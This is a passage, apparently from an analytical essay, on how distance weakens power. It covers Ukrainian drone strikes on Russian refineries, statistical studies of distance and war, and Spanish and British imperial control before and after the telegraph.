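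Ukraine's larger drones fly the whole distance themselves. The manufacturer Fire Point says its FP-1 carries 60 kg of explosive up to 1,600 km and costs about $55,000. It can carry about twice as much over a shorter distance. *Ukraine is hitting Russian oil, petrochemicals, and strike bases* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine hit a refinery in Tatarstan, about 1,130 km from the front, in November 2026. According to *Ar droniem trāpīts piecām lielākajām Krievijas naftas pārstrādes rūpnīcām*, on the Latvian site Jauns.lv, the Ukrainian general staff also claimed a hit on Omsk in Siberia, well over 2,000 km away, and Russian officials counted more than 100 drones in each of three other regional attacks.

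A hundred FP-1 drones would cost $5.5 million and carry six tons of explosive, less than half the weight of one of the bombs dropped on Fordow. That much explosive can do great damage to a refinery, where the distillation columns stand in the open, but it would do nothing to a plant inside a mountain, like Fordow.

Distance still weakens these attacks, because the drones have to cross defended country. If the defenders shot down 10 percent of the remaining drones over every 100 km, 81 percent would still be flying after 200 km but only about 35 percent after 1,000 km, so each drone that arrived would in effect have cost $158,000. That loss rate is invented, but Russia claimed to have shot down 343 drones in one night in late November, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*. These losses also form a gradient,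 although it comes from the enemy's defences and takes off a constant percentage over each stretch instead of a constant amount.

How much the attacks appear to have cut Russian refining depends a good deal on the starting date. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) cites two industry sources who told Reuters that the attacks had cut refining by 45 percent since late October, from more than 700,000 tons a day to about 400,000, and had disrupted or stopped 15 of the 35 largest refineries. But UNN's *Ukrainian drone strikes cut oil refining in Russia by 45%* (2026) reports that the November average was still above 500,000 tons, only 5 to 10 percent below September and October.

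Both figures can be right. Ukraine stopped attacking refineries for about two weeks in October, reportedly because President Trump demanded it. Output had probably recovered by the time the attacks resumed, so the 45 percent fall is measured from a high point. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) counts about 60 percent of refining capacity as affected that month, but an affected refinery may still be producing.

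The record of individual plants is more informative about denial. Ukraine's defence ministry said the attack of 25 November was at least the tenth on the Syzran refinery since August 2025, or about one every seven weeks, according to Defence24's *Ukraine has hit Russian refineries and an airport. More successful deep-strike attacks* (2026). Syzran had shut down after an attack in September, and the Russians had just spent two months repairing it. Ukraine can keep such a plant closed much of the time, as long as it keeps making drones faster than Russia can repair distillation units. Its defence ministry says production and procurement of long-range drones tripled in 2026 (Stanovych, 2026, *Ukraine says its strikes have knocked out more than 51% of Russia's oil refining capacity*).

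Ukraine gets outside help. It has used American intelligence to choose some targets, and its general staff said a resistance group inside Russia had helped with the attack on Syzran. It also depends on allies who can ask it to stop. Wohlstetter had expected satellites and data processing to widen the gap between large and smaller states, because only the largest could afford to watch the whole world. Cheap drones have narrowed part of that gap, at least for a country whose allies have satellites.

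Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian refineries are meant to deprive the Russian army of fuel, reduce the government's oil revenue and make Russians discontented enough to force negotiations. By mid-November the drones had not won back any of the Donbas region. The Kremlin was then still demanding all of it as a condition for a ceasefire, according to ČT24's *Ukrajinské údery na ruské rafinerie výrazně snížily objem zpracování ropy, píše Reuters*.

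| | Distance covered | Payload | Approximate cost | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | over 6,000 miles | one nuclear warhead | $350 million each to replace, with silos | warning radars, satellites | never used in war |
| B-2 over Kosovo, 1999 | about 5,000 miles | up to 16 bombs of 900 kg | $2–5 million a flight | tankers; other aircraft from nearby bases | under 3% of NATO's bombs and missiles |
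| B-2 over Iran, 2025 | about 7,000 miles | two bombs of 13.6 tons | $2.4–6.3 million a flight | tankers, fighters, Israeli attacks on air defences | heavy damage to enrichment plants |
| Drones from lorries, 2025 | a few km | about 3 kg | up to a few thousand dollars each | lorries inside Russia, mobile networks | about 20 to 41 aircraft hit |
| Long-range drones, November 2026 | 1,000 to over 2,000 km | 60 kg or more | $55,000 each | mass production, allied intelligence | refining down 5–10% on average, 45% at the lowest |

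### Cyber operations

Computer code crosses the world in under a second and can be copied for free. Almost all the expense of a cyber operation comes from finding a way into the target and learning how it works, which an attacker often has to do again for each new target.

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The computers that controlled them were not connected to the internet, so somebody apparently had to carry the code in on a memory stick or a contractor's laptop. Even a cyberattack may therefore have needed a person near the target. Iran soon replaced the centrifuges, and the United States bombed the plant in 2025.

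An attacker who has entered a network can steal from it or shut it down until the defenders find the way in and close it. Defenders can also disconnect the machines or operate them by hand. The attacker cannot use code to arrest anyone, guard a building or stop an engineer from bringing in a new part.

### Governing by threat

A power with long-range weapons might try to govern without occupying territory, by threatening to destroy whatever people use to disobey it. Boulding thought that systems of threats tend to break down, because people gradually stop believing a threat that is never carried out. Eventually somebody defies the threat, and the power has to pay for a strike or lose its credibility. The power also has to know whether people are obeying.

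Iran shows how hard it can be to find out what bombing has left behind. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited Iranian facilities almost every day. Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites since. They cannot account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and the American government has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The agency does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The bombs destroyed machinery, but they also gave Iran a reason to shut out the inspectors who could have checked what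 was left.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but there was still no settlement in November. That month American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island and Iran launched drones towards Bahrain, as reported in JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said the same month that "nothing is half a world away anymore", but Iran's drones cannot reach America. They threaten Americans in Bahrain because the United States keeps a naval headquarters there.

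In Kosovo, NATO followed its bombing with an occupation. Nearly 50,000 soldiers went in after Yugoslavia withdrew, about one for every 40 inhabitants, and a smaller force was still there 25 years later. At the original ratio, occupying Iran, which has around 90 million people, would require more than two million soldiers, well above the number on active duty in the American armed forces.

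## Statistical and laboratory tests of the distance effect

Britain, the United States and Ukraine all managed to fight or strike far from home. Studying only their campaigns leaves out the states that never tried, perhaps because the target was too far away. To include those states, political scientists list every pair of countries in every year and compare how often near and distant pairs fight. Distant pairs fight less often, but it is much harder to show that loss of strength is the reason.

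### Discounting power for distance

Most of this research measures strength with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and soldiers. According to the textbook *The Balance of Power and War*, almost every study of conflict uses it.

CINC describes home strength, so researchers have to adjust it for distance. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, did this in *The War Trap* (1981), a book that predicts which states start wars from what they could expect to gain. His calculations need little information. *War*, an online review of the book, names alliances, signs of strength such as fuel use, and the distance from a country's centre of power to the nearest point of the other country. The discount is

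adjusted capability = C^p, where p = log₁₀(d/m + 10 − e)

Here C is the country's share of world capability, d is the distance in miles, m is the number of miles an army can travel in a day, and e is about 2.718. Because C is a fraction, a larger p makes the result smaller. Bueno de Mesquita set m at 250 miles a day up to 1918, 375 from 1919 to 1945, and 500 after that.

Suppose A has 20 percent of world capability, B has 10 percent, and they are 5,000 miles apart. In 1950 the journey takes 10 days, p is 1.24, and A arrives with 13.6 percent. In 1900 it takes 20 days, p is 1.44, and A arrives with 9.9 percent. On B's soil, A would therefore be over a third stronger than B in 1950 but slightly weaker in 1900. The weaker country loses a larger share of its strength over the same distance. In 1950, A loses 32 percent on this journey, and B would lose 42 percent.

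Bueno de Mesquita assumed the shape of this curve rather than estimating it from the results of wars. He also gave every army in a period the same speed, whether it was crossing an ocean or the Himalayas, which is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's transport figures. For journeys of less than about 2.7 days, p is below 1, so the adjustment oddly increases a country's strength, which is why the example leaves B's home score unadjusted.

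The score that goes into the formula is also a problem. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) calls it a category mistake to treat such an index as a state's overall ability to impose its will, because power has many dimensions and depends on the relationship between the two sides. Similarly, Boulding thought in 1962 that measuring strength would be difficult but possible, but by 1989 he thought it "virtually impossible" (Pickering, *Proximity, maps and conflict*, 2012).

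### Relative power and size

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether countries fight more when they are evenly matched or when one is much stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that people miss how relative power and disputes are related if they ignore the loss-of-strength gradient.

In the example of A and B, the home scores give a ratio of 2 to 1, but the adjusted ratio in 1900 is about 1 to 1 at B's home and more than 5 to 1 at A's. If evenly matched countries do fight more, a war on B's soil fits the theory, but a researcher who used the home scores would count it as a war in which one side was much stronger.

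A power ratio adjusted for distance may predict disputes better than the raw ratio even if relative power has no effect, because distance predicts disputes by itself. A fair test therefore has to include distance as a separate variable.

Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, emphasized size more. He used a gravity model, in which contact between two places rises with the size of each and falls with the distance between them. He argued that this pattern is stronger than any other found in statistical studies of pairs of states. Unequal pairs fight less, other things being equal, but greater power raises the risk of conflict. If A doubles its capability while B stays the same, the pair becomes more unequal, which lowers the risk, and A becomes more powerful, which raises it. In Hegre's results, the increase is larger than the decrease. This agrees with Boulding's idea that strong states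 can reach farther. But Hegre says that large countries have both stronger incentives and greater ability to fight, so his result does not show whether incentive or ability matters.

### How large the effect is

In *The Death of Distance?*, Buhaug and Gleditsch (2006) estimated the effect of distance on disputes between states, controlling for alliances, major powers, democracy and other factors. Two states 412 km apart (the 5th percentile of all pairs) were more than three times as likely to be in a dispute as two states 15,835 km apart (the 95th percentile).

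Pickering made the same kind of comparison for the years 1946 to 1998, using five measures of distance.

| Measure of distance | Near pair (km) | Distant pair (km) | How many times likelier the near pair is to be in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest points, or capitals if over 950 km apart | 552 | 15,987 | 4.2 |
| Nearest points | 507 | 14,847 | 4.7 |
| Farthest points | 2,083 | 17,155 | 19.7 |
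| Capitals | 1,297 | 15,987 | 23.8 |
| Average | 1,411 | 15,928 | 32.9 |

Estimates of the distance effect range from 4 to 33, so quoting a single figure makes little sense. The estimates based on nearest points are low partly because the comparison starts at about 500 km and leaves out states that share a border. Distances between capitals, by contrast, can overstate how far apart neighbors are: Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 km apart, though their countries share a border. Many researchers use capitals anyway, and *Calculating Historical Intercapital Distances* (2018) describes the usual data as poorly documented.

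None of these measures includes forward bases. Pickering left distant bases and most overseas possessions out of his maps, because including them would make France a neighbour of Brazil through French Guiana. This is sensible, but it means the American soldiers who moved from Japan to Korea in 1950 count as coming from the United States. The data may therefore make strength look less sensitive to distance than it is.

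Wars are too rare to allow very precise estimates of the distance effect. Pickering's data for 1946 to 2001 contain 553,274 pair-years, and only 294, about 1 in 1,900, were years of war. With distance as the only variable, his estimates imply that two bordering states have about a 1 in 470 chance of being at war in a given year, compared with about 1 in 2,200 for two states 5,000 km apart.

Pickering estimates that doubling the distance between two countries' nearest points lowers the odds of a lesser dispute by about 29 percent and the odds of war by about 22 percent. If distance prevents wars by wearing down armies, it should reduce the odds of a large war more, because small incidents need few supplies. Neighbours probably have so many small disputes because they are in constant contact and can seize each other's fishing boats or shoot across the border. Coalitions complicate the comparison.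 Colombia and Ethiopia each sent a battalion to Korea, so they count as distant countries at war, but American ships carried their troops.

Boulding's model also implies that distance weakens the side that travels. Pickering measured distance from each state's capital to the other's border, which might have tested this, but the two measures gave identical estimates. The estimates could hardly have differed much if each pair of states appears in the data in both directions with the same outcome. Finding out whose strength distance reduces requires knowing who attacked and where they fought.

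### Weak reach or weak motives

Neighbours have more to fight over, such as borders, rivers and minorities with relatives on the other side, so wars could be less common between distant states even if distance did not weaken armies. The absence of war between Bolivia and Laos, for example, is better explained by their lack of disputes than by the expense of moving an army. Buhaug and Gleditsch considered this objection and rejected the idea that territorial disputes alone explain the effect of distance.

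Countries also fight for reasons other than territory. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2010), in *War and Relatedness*, found that genetically closer populations are more likely to go to war with each other, even after controlling for many measures of geographic distance. They think related populations share more issues to quarrel about. Related populations also tend to live near each other, so if a study omits relatedness, some of its effect will look like an effect of distance. In *Geographic Proximity, Trade and International Conflict/Cooperation* (2006), the effect of distance depends on trade. Trade should not shorten an army's journey, so this result is easier to explain if distance is partly a proxy for how much two countries interact.

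Having a reason to fight far away can also lead a state to build the forces to do so. Markowitz and Fariss (2018), in *Power, proximity, and democracy*, asked why only some powerful states build forces that can operate at a distance. They scored each country's surroundings by the location and wealth of other states and by how compatible their interests were. States in more competitive surroundings tended to have more naval tonnage. A country without a navy may have chosen not to build one because it had no reason to fight overseas.

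Another approach is to measure performance only in wars that happened. In *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, published in 19FortyFive, Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke summarise their research of this kind, which found that the United States performs worse the farther from home it fights. This approach removes the problem of wars that nobody wanted to start, but Hulme and Gartzke say that strength, interest and information all decline with distance, and any of these might explain the worse performance. The United States could bring its full military power to Vietnam, and they blame its defeat there on a lack of resolve. The opponents also differed, since the United States fought Grenada and Panama near home and China far away.

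A change in the price of transport is more helpful, because it alters reach without immediately altering what a state wants. In *Going the Distance*, Markowitz and Fariss (2013) studied what determines how far states send their forces, using data on the whole system of states from 1870 to 1936 and on all militarised disputes from 1870 to 2000. They found that states used force farther away, and more often, when it became cheaper to do so. This is the best evidence from real conflicts that reach matters, but it is imperfect because steamships also carried traders and settlers, who gave governments new reasons to fight in distant places.

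### Where rebels fight

Civil wars allow a different comparison because the government and the rebels are in the same country. Buhaug's *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (2010) argues that battles should occur where the two sides are about equally strong. A stronger government keeps more of its strength in remote provinces, so its civil wars should start farther from the capital. Buhaug tested this prediction with data on where conflicts began, and later researchers usually cite the paper as supporting it.

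*Hit where it hurts*, a study of rebels who want to take over the central government, fits the same idea. Stronger groups tend to head fairly directly for the capital, middling ones zigzag, and the weakest move in spirals. But rebels are less likely to march on the capital if they hold places they value, so their route depends on what they want as well as what they can reach.

Motive matters even more when some rebels want a new government and others want a new country. Buhaug and Gates (2002), in *The Geography of Civil War*, located the battle zones of all civil wars from 1946 to 2000 and found that whether rebels sought secession affected how far from the capital they fought. Buhaug and Rød (2006), in *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001*, divided Africa into squares of 100 by 100 km and found that wars over territory tended to occur far from the capital and near borders,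 while wars over who should govern tended to occur near the capital. The government's strength presumably falls with distance in both cases, so the difference comes largely from the rebels' aims.

The number of armed groups also matters. *'Capital punishment'*, a study of civil wars from 1975 to 2011, found that fighting in the capital was less likely when two sides were evenly balanced and more likely when there were several evenly matched groups. A model with only two powers on a line cannot produce this result. Schelling similarly objected that the model left out third parties.

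Some evidence seems to contradict the gradient directly. *State Capacity, Insurgency, and Civil War* uses night-time light to measure how much control a state has in each part of its territory, and finds that civil wars are more likely to break out where the state has more control. Koren (2018), who wrote the study with Anoop Sarbahi, adds in *When Fighting Breaks Out* that weak countries still have more civil wars than strong ones, so the pattern reverses only within countries.

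This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that war occurs wherever the state is weakest. It is easier to reconcile with Boulding's model, which predicts fighting where the two sides are equally strong, so a province with neither soldiers nor rebels may be quiet. Lights also indicate population and wealth, so well-lit places may be worth more to both sides.

### Fixed costs in the laboratory

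Unlike historians, experimenters can make a prize worth the same to everyone. The experiment in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict, which a side must pay regardless of how hard it fights. As the paper's model predicted, higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more likely. These are places that only one side is willing to fight for, so no conflict occurs there.

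In a textbook model of contests, raising a fixed entry fee can create a frontier even if the gradient and the value of the place stay the same. Suppose A and B compete for a place worth 100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each unit of effort costs B three times as much as A because B is farther away. If each side chooses the effort that maximizes its expected gain, B wins a quarter of the time and expects to gain 6.25 after the cost of its effort. B therefore still fights if the entry fee is 5, but stays away if it is 10, leaving the place to A. At the higher fee, B fights only where its effort costs less than about 2.2 times as much as A's.

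In every version of the experiment, the median participant behaved much as the theory predicted. This supports Boulding's view that people respond to costs by dividing up territory, and it rules out differences in motive as an explanation. But the experimenters set the costs themselves, so they could not learn whether real armies face similar ones. They also tested the cost of entry, not the cost of each extra mile. The result therefore fits Wohlstetter's point about harbours better than it fits a steady loss of strength across the ocean. An army that has to build a port before it can fight faces a large fixed cost, which may keep a weaker rival away.

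### Whether distance matters less than it did

Buhaug and Gleditsch found that distance continued to affect disputes and wars as the world became more globalised, and that it affected more globalised states just as much as others. They explain this by relative cost. If a nearby war costs 10 and a distant one costs 100, and better transport halves both, the nearby war still costs a tenth as much as the distant one.

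This does not conflict with Markowitz and Fariss's finding that cheaper transport leads states to fight farther away. Cheaper transport lets a government with 60 to spend afford a distant war that it could not afford before, even if near wars remain more common. Their finding matters more for Boulding's model, because B's survival depends on whether A can arrive with enough strength, not on whether A could have attacked somebody closer for less.

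The statistics may also hide a change in the reach of the strongest states, because the number of states has grown so much. It rose from fewer than 70 in 1946 to more than 190 now, which raised the number of pairs from about 2,100 to about 18,000. Most of the new pairs are like Bolivia and Laos, which are far apart, have little to quarrel about, and could not send a large force against each other. The peaceful years of these pairs keep the estimated effect of distance large, even if the United States can now fight almost anywhere.

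## Imperial and diplomatic control before and after the telegraph

Before the telegraph, rulers governed distant provinces by letter, and the news in a letter could be months old when it reached the capital. Spain governed most of its American empire this way for three centuries. Britain governed India by letter until the 1860s and then by telegraph, so India offers a rough test of how much easier governing becomes when news travels faster.

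### Philip II and his papers

Philip II, king of Spain from 1556 to 1598, also ruled the Low Countries, much of Italy, the Philippines and, from 1580, Portugal and its colonies. A letter from Madrid to Brussels usually took two to three weeks. An exchange of letters with America took one to two years, according to *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), a translation of a 1960 article. Exchanges with Manila took even longer, because letters crossed the Pacific on a trading ship that sailed about once a year, and any that missed it had to wait for the next. *L’empire du soleil couchant*, a book on communication between Manila, Mexico and Madrid, describes soldiers, priests and judges who wrote their reports to fit this timetable. Most of them also had some stake in the ship's trade, which may have affected what they reported.

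The historian Geoffrey Parker thinks Philip II suffered from too much information as well as late information. Macpherson (2000), reviewing Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II*, calls Philip one of the best informed monarchs of his period. Good couriers covered up to 185 km a day, and he often had news from Europe well before his opponents did. But he wanted to make every important decision himself, and many unimportant ones. He received about 1,250 petitions in March 1571, or 40 a day. Parker (2020), in *The Altamira Collection and the history of the Dutch Revolt*, describes a private archive that held tens of thousands of notes in the king's hand. An editor filled 436 printed pages with half of one volume of these notes and the replies to them. The archive had at least 100 similar volumes, which at that rate would fill about 87,000 pages.

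Philip complained that he had so much business he no longer knew what he was saying or doing (The Spectator, 1998). In 1584 someone at his court complained that petty details left him no time for the most important matters (The Herald, *Imprudent King*). Philip tried delegating, setting priorities and having his secretaries shorten documents, but none of this helped much. By the end of 1585 he had fourteen councils with overlapping members and duties, and all of them sent him papers.

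Philip's confidence in his own information made things worse. When he planned the invasion of England, he ordered the Marquis of Santa Cruz, a veteran admiral, not to deviate from his instructions, because the king "has complete information on the present state of affairs in all areas" (quoted in Church Times, 2016). Santa Cruz died before the fleet sailed. His successor, the Duke of Medina Sidonia, had to meet an army under the Duke of Parma on the Flemish coast, but neither commander had a reliable way to tell the other when he would be ready. Philip's plan gave them little freedom to change it and had no fallback. Parker nevertheless thinks that English ships and the weather did more to defeat the Armada than any commander's decision.

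It is hard to tell how much of this was Philip's fault. If he had meddled less, he would have read fewer papers, but someone else would have had to read them. His son, Philip III, left most business to a favourite, the Duke of Lerma, and the American empire carried on much as before, so the king's personal attention was probably not what held it together.

### Obeying without carrying out

Officials in America had a legal way to refuse an order. A viceroy who thought an order would do harm could declare "I obey but do not carry out" (*obedezco pero no cumplo*). Phelan traces the formula to a principle of Roman law that a prince cannot will an injustice. By using it, the official accepted the king's authority but took responsibility for waiting until the king knew the local facts. He had to justify himself at once to the Council of the Indies, which ran the American empire from Spain. If the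 council repeated the order instead of changing it, the official could use the formula again. Two rounds of this delayed a law by two to four years.

A review on the history site Not Even Past, of a book by Alejandro Cañeque, describes the formula as a prerogative that officials in Spanish America used in some cases. It says the formula is not proof that nobody there respected the law, as people sometimes claim. Officials had to use it carefully, because the council could demote, fine or imprison an official who refused the wrong order.

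In 1601 and 1609 the Spanish crown ordered a large cut in the work that Indians had to do for the colonists. Epidemics had killed so many Indians in Mexico that the survivors could barely feed the cities. The viceroys and the high court in Mexico accepted that the Indians needed relief, but feared the decrees would turn a food shortage into a famine, so they acknowledged the decrees without carrying them out. These officials knew more about the harvest than anyone in Madrid, and they may have been right. But the Indians suffered for that decision, and they had less influence over it than the colonists who wanted their labour.

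The crown also had ways to control officials that did not depend on fast letters. At the end of an official's term, a judge held a public trial of his conduct, called a *residencia*, at which anyone could bring charges. The crown could also order a *visita*, a secret inspection, at any time. It deliberately gave the same work to several bodies. The viceroy, the high court, the Church and the treasury officials could all write directly to the council, so no viceroy could easily hide his failures from it.

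A trial of this kind deals with the principal-agent problem even when news travels slowly. Suppose an official can make 10,000 pesos by ignoring an order, and the trial has a 40 percent chance of catching him. With a fine of more than 25,000 pesos, he can expect to lose money by disobeying, whether the order took a week or a year to arrive. The deterrent weakens if convicted officials escape punishment, and the council in Spain often reversed or changed sentences, sometimes probably because the official had friends at court. If it let off half of those convicted, the fine would have to exceed 50,000 pesos. The Marquis of Montesclaros, a viceroy of Peru, was not a neutral witness, since he was subject to inspections and trials himself. He compared them to gusts of wind in the street, which raise dust and make everyone cover their heads.

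Phelan borrowed his explanation of the system from Andrew Gunder Frank's work on Soviet industry. Spanish officials received contradictory orders, such as to protect the Indians and to make the colonies profitable. No one could satisfy all of them, so an official had to guess which ones his superiors cared about that year. This gave him room to adapt to local conditions, but it also meant that the council could nearly always find a broken rule if it wanted to punish him.

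Adrian Masters argues in *We, the King* that virtually all of the crown's decrees for America began as petitions from its subjects, whereas Phelan described orders that began in Spain and met resistance in America. Masters adds that ministers often copied the petitioners' wording into the law. By Philip's death in 1598, the council had issued more than 110,000 pages of decrees, about four pages a day since its foundation in 1524. Most of the decrees granted minor privileges, but some petitions raised broader questions. In the 1580s Pedro Rengifo, a man of mixed Spanish and Indian descent, asked the council to let such men become priests. Augustinian friars opposed him, and the council had no clear preference. It may have let Rengifo win because he brought an impressive file.

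If Masters is right, the paper on Philip's desk reflected people's requests for decisions more than his control. A ruler who mostly answers requests needs less local knowledge because petitioners supply it, though each supplies only what helps his own case.

### What delay cost Spain

Communication delays made Spanish rule slow to change and easy for officials to exploit. They also left the colonies to face sudden attacks alone. Francis Drake captured Santo Domingo in January 1586, held it for about a month, and moved on to Cartagena before any order from Madrid could have arrived.

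In 1577 the Spanish crown sent towns in America a list of 50 questions about their land, people and history. Brendecke (2012) argues in *Imperio e información* that collecting information at the centre did not steadily concentrate power there. The people who answered had their own reasons for describing things as they did. A review in *Not Even Past* says that the mass of surviving paper shows how little Spain's rulers understood, though earlier historians took it as a sign that the crown saw everything.

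The delay did not cause Spain to lose its empire, though. Phelan credits the Church and the royal bureaucracy with keeping it stable for three centuries with little use of the army. This was stability for the people in charge, and there were revolts, but few empires that large have lasted as long.

Philip II's experience in the Low Countries suggests that slow letters were not the main threat to his empire. The Low Countries were only two or three weeks from Madrid, and Philip sent his regent there, Margaret of Parma, detailed and restrictive instructions. He still lost touch with opinion in the country, turned his attention to the Mediterranean in the early 1560s, and faced a revolt that ended with the northern provinces independent. Spain kept its American colonies, even though a letter and its answer took a year or more. The two places differed in many other ways, however. The Dutch rebels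 were rich, many were Protestant, and England helped them, while Spanish settlers in America wanted the crown's protection and its jobs.

Spanish rule in America ran into more trouble when the crown tried to tighten it. In 1781, after a royal inspector in New Granada (roughly modern Colombia) raised taxes without the usual bargaining, thousands of people marched towards Bogotá. Phelan later called that bargaining an unwritten constitution. The empire on the mainland broke up only after Napoleon captured the Spanish king in 1808, when officials in America no longer knew whom to obey.

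### From sailing ship to cable

Britain's East India Company faced delays in India much like Spain's in America. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, traces how they shrank.

| Date | How a message travelled between Britain and India | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| until the 1830s | sailing ship around Africa | 4 to 6 months |
| 1830 | first steamer from Bombay to Suez, then through Egypt and Europe | 59 days |
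| 1850s | regular steamers on both sides of Egypt | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 1865 | telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | over 6 days on average |
| 1865 | telegraph through Russia and Persia | over 17 days on average |
| 1870 | British undersea cable | 6 hours |
| about 1900 | undersea cable | 1 to 2 hours |

The cable carried messages about 600 times as fast as a sailing ship, but the speed of moving soldiers improved much less. The voyage from England to Bombay still took three weeks in 1913, about a seventh of the time it had taken under sail.

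Telegrams were fast but expensive. On the land lines of 1865, a 20-word message cost £2 17s, or about 2s 10d a word. Operators who knew little English often garbled the text, and the British government disliked sending secrets through foreign offices. The cable was more reliable, but for much of the late nineteenth century a word to India cost around four shillings. At that rate a 2,000-word report would have cost £400, several years' wages for a labourer. Officials therefore telegraphed a few sentences and sent the explanation by steamer, so London got the news in hours but waited weeks for much of the local knowledge needed to judge it.

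For about its first ten years, the telegraph in India helped the government in Calcutta direct the provinces but did very little to help London direct Calcutta. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, had a line to Bombay working by 1854, and boasted that an exchange that once took a month now took less than a day. During the great rebellion of 1857, a correspondent of *The Times* thought that without the telegraph the British commander would have lost the effect of half his force. But London did not hear of the outbreak for 40 days.

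After 1870 London interfered more in the government of India. In 1875 the viceroy, Lord Northbrook, passed a tariff law without consulting London, and Lord Salisbury, the minister for India, insisted that Northbrook's government consult it in future. A governor-general of Dalhousie's generation could have replied that consultation would take months, but the telegraph had since removed that objection.

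### Frere without a cable and Lytton with one

In 1878 two British officials pushed Benjamin Disraeli's government into wars it had not chosen. Only one of them had a direct telegraph link to London.

Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner in southern Africa, wanted to unite the region under British rule and saw the Zulu kingdom as an obstacle. Telegrams from London went by cable only as far as the Atlantic islands and then by steamer to Cape Town, so they took around three weeks to arrive. The cabinet, worried about Russia and Afghanistan, told Frere that it did not want a Zulu war. On 11 December 1878, Frere nevertheless sent the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, an ultimatum that required him to disband his army. The full terms reached London around the beginning of January. British troops invaded on 11 January, before a reply could have reached Frere.

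On 22 January, at Isandlwana, the Zulus killed more than 1,300 men of the invading force. The news reached London on 11 February. The government censured Frere but at first left him in his post, and it sent large reinforcements to win the war he had started, since it could hardly refuse without accepting a humiliating defeat. The delay therefore let Frere both act alone and commit his superiors to a war they would find hard to abandon.

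In November 1878 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the colonial secretary, had warned Disraeli that he could not control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could even with one.

The telegraph did not ensure that officials abroad obeyed London. In September 1878 ministers told Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, to wait before sending a mission to Afghanistan, and not to send it through the Khyber Pass. He sent it through the pass anyway, and Afghan officers turned it back at the border. Disraeli was furious at Lytton's disobedience, but the cabinet felt unable to ignore the public insult, and Britain was at war with Afghanistan by the end of November.

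Because the cable brought news to London quickly, the cabinet could debate its response, and it made Lytton send the Afghan ruler one more demand before the fighting began. The cabinet made the final decision for war in Afghanistan, whereas Frere made it in Zululand. But Lytton, like Frere, had created the situation that his superiors then had to deal with. This suggests that fast communication helps ministers respond to an official more than it helps them restrain him, though two cases under one government cannot prove it, particularly since Disraeli had sympathised with Lytton's ambitions before they went wrong.

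Britain had a cable to Durban by the end of 1879 and soon used it during a war against the Boers. In February 1881 the government wanted to negotiate, so it telegraphed General George Colley that he could agree to a truce and should give the Boer leaders a reasonable time to answer. Colley gave them 48 hours. Paul Kruger, the leader he wrote to, was away, and the letter took about a week to reach him. When the 48 hours passed without a reply, Colley occupied Majuba Hill, where the Boers attacked and killed him. The telegraph had carried the government's instructions 7,000 miles quickly, but ministers did not know how long a letter would take to travel the last stretch on horseback.

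### Ambassadors and the end of diplomacy

When Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, received his first diplomatic telegram in the 1860s, he exclaimed that it was the end of diplomacy. *Delegated Diplomacy* (Spokojny 2023), a review of David Lindsey's book on how ambassadors establish trust, repeats the story. Palmerston feared that nobody would need ambassadors if ministers could talk to each other directly. Ambassadors survived, partly because a telegram does not make its sender believable.

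Before the telegraph, British officials abroad had a great deal of freedom. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* points out that officials on the spot often started British wars in nineteenth-century Asia, and that a war could be over before London heard of it. Slow mail could leave a diplomat on his own for months, but he still needed his government's consent to commit his country. In 1809 David Erskine, the British minister in Washington, made an agreement with the United States that went beyond his instructions. London rejected it and recalled him, and the Americans, who had already reopened trade with Britain, had to close it again.

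In *Under the Wire*, David Nickles, a historian at the US State Department, uses the War of 1812, the Trent affair of 1861 and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917 to test the telegraph's effect. He finds that telegraphy helped to centralise foreign ministries but, according to Publishers Weekly, also concludes that it did not always take away diplomats' autonomy. Both can be true, because a ministry can make more decisions itself and still leave an ambassador to judge when to deliver a message, how firmly to put it and what to report back.

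The telegraph also brought new work and new risks. *Under the Wire*, Steury's (2004) review of Nickles's book, describes diplomats unused to sustained labour who now had to encode and encipher their messages as well as write them. Codes did not always keep the messages secret. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the First World War. A messenger carrying a sealed letter would have been slower, but the British would have had to catch him to copy it.

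### The Trent affair

On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, Captain Charles Wilkes of the US Navy stopped the *Trent*, a British mail steamer, near Cuba and removed two envoys of the rebel Confederacy. The British government regarded this as an insult and a breach of the law of the sea. The Atlantic cable of 1858 had failed after a few weeks, and no other worked until 1866, so the British and US governments had to send messages by steamer.

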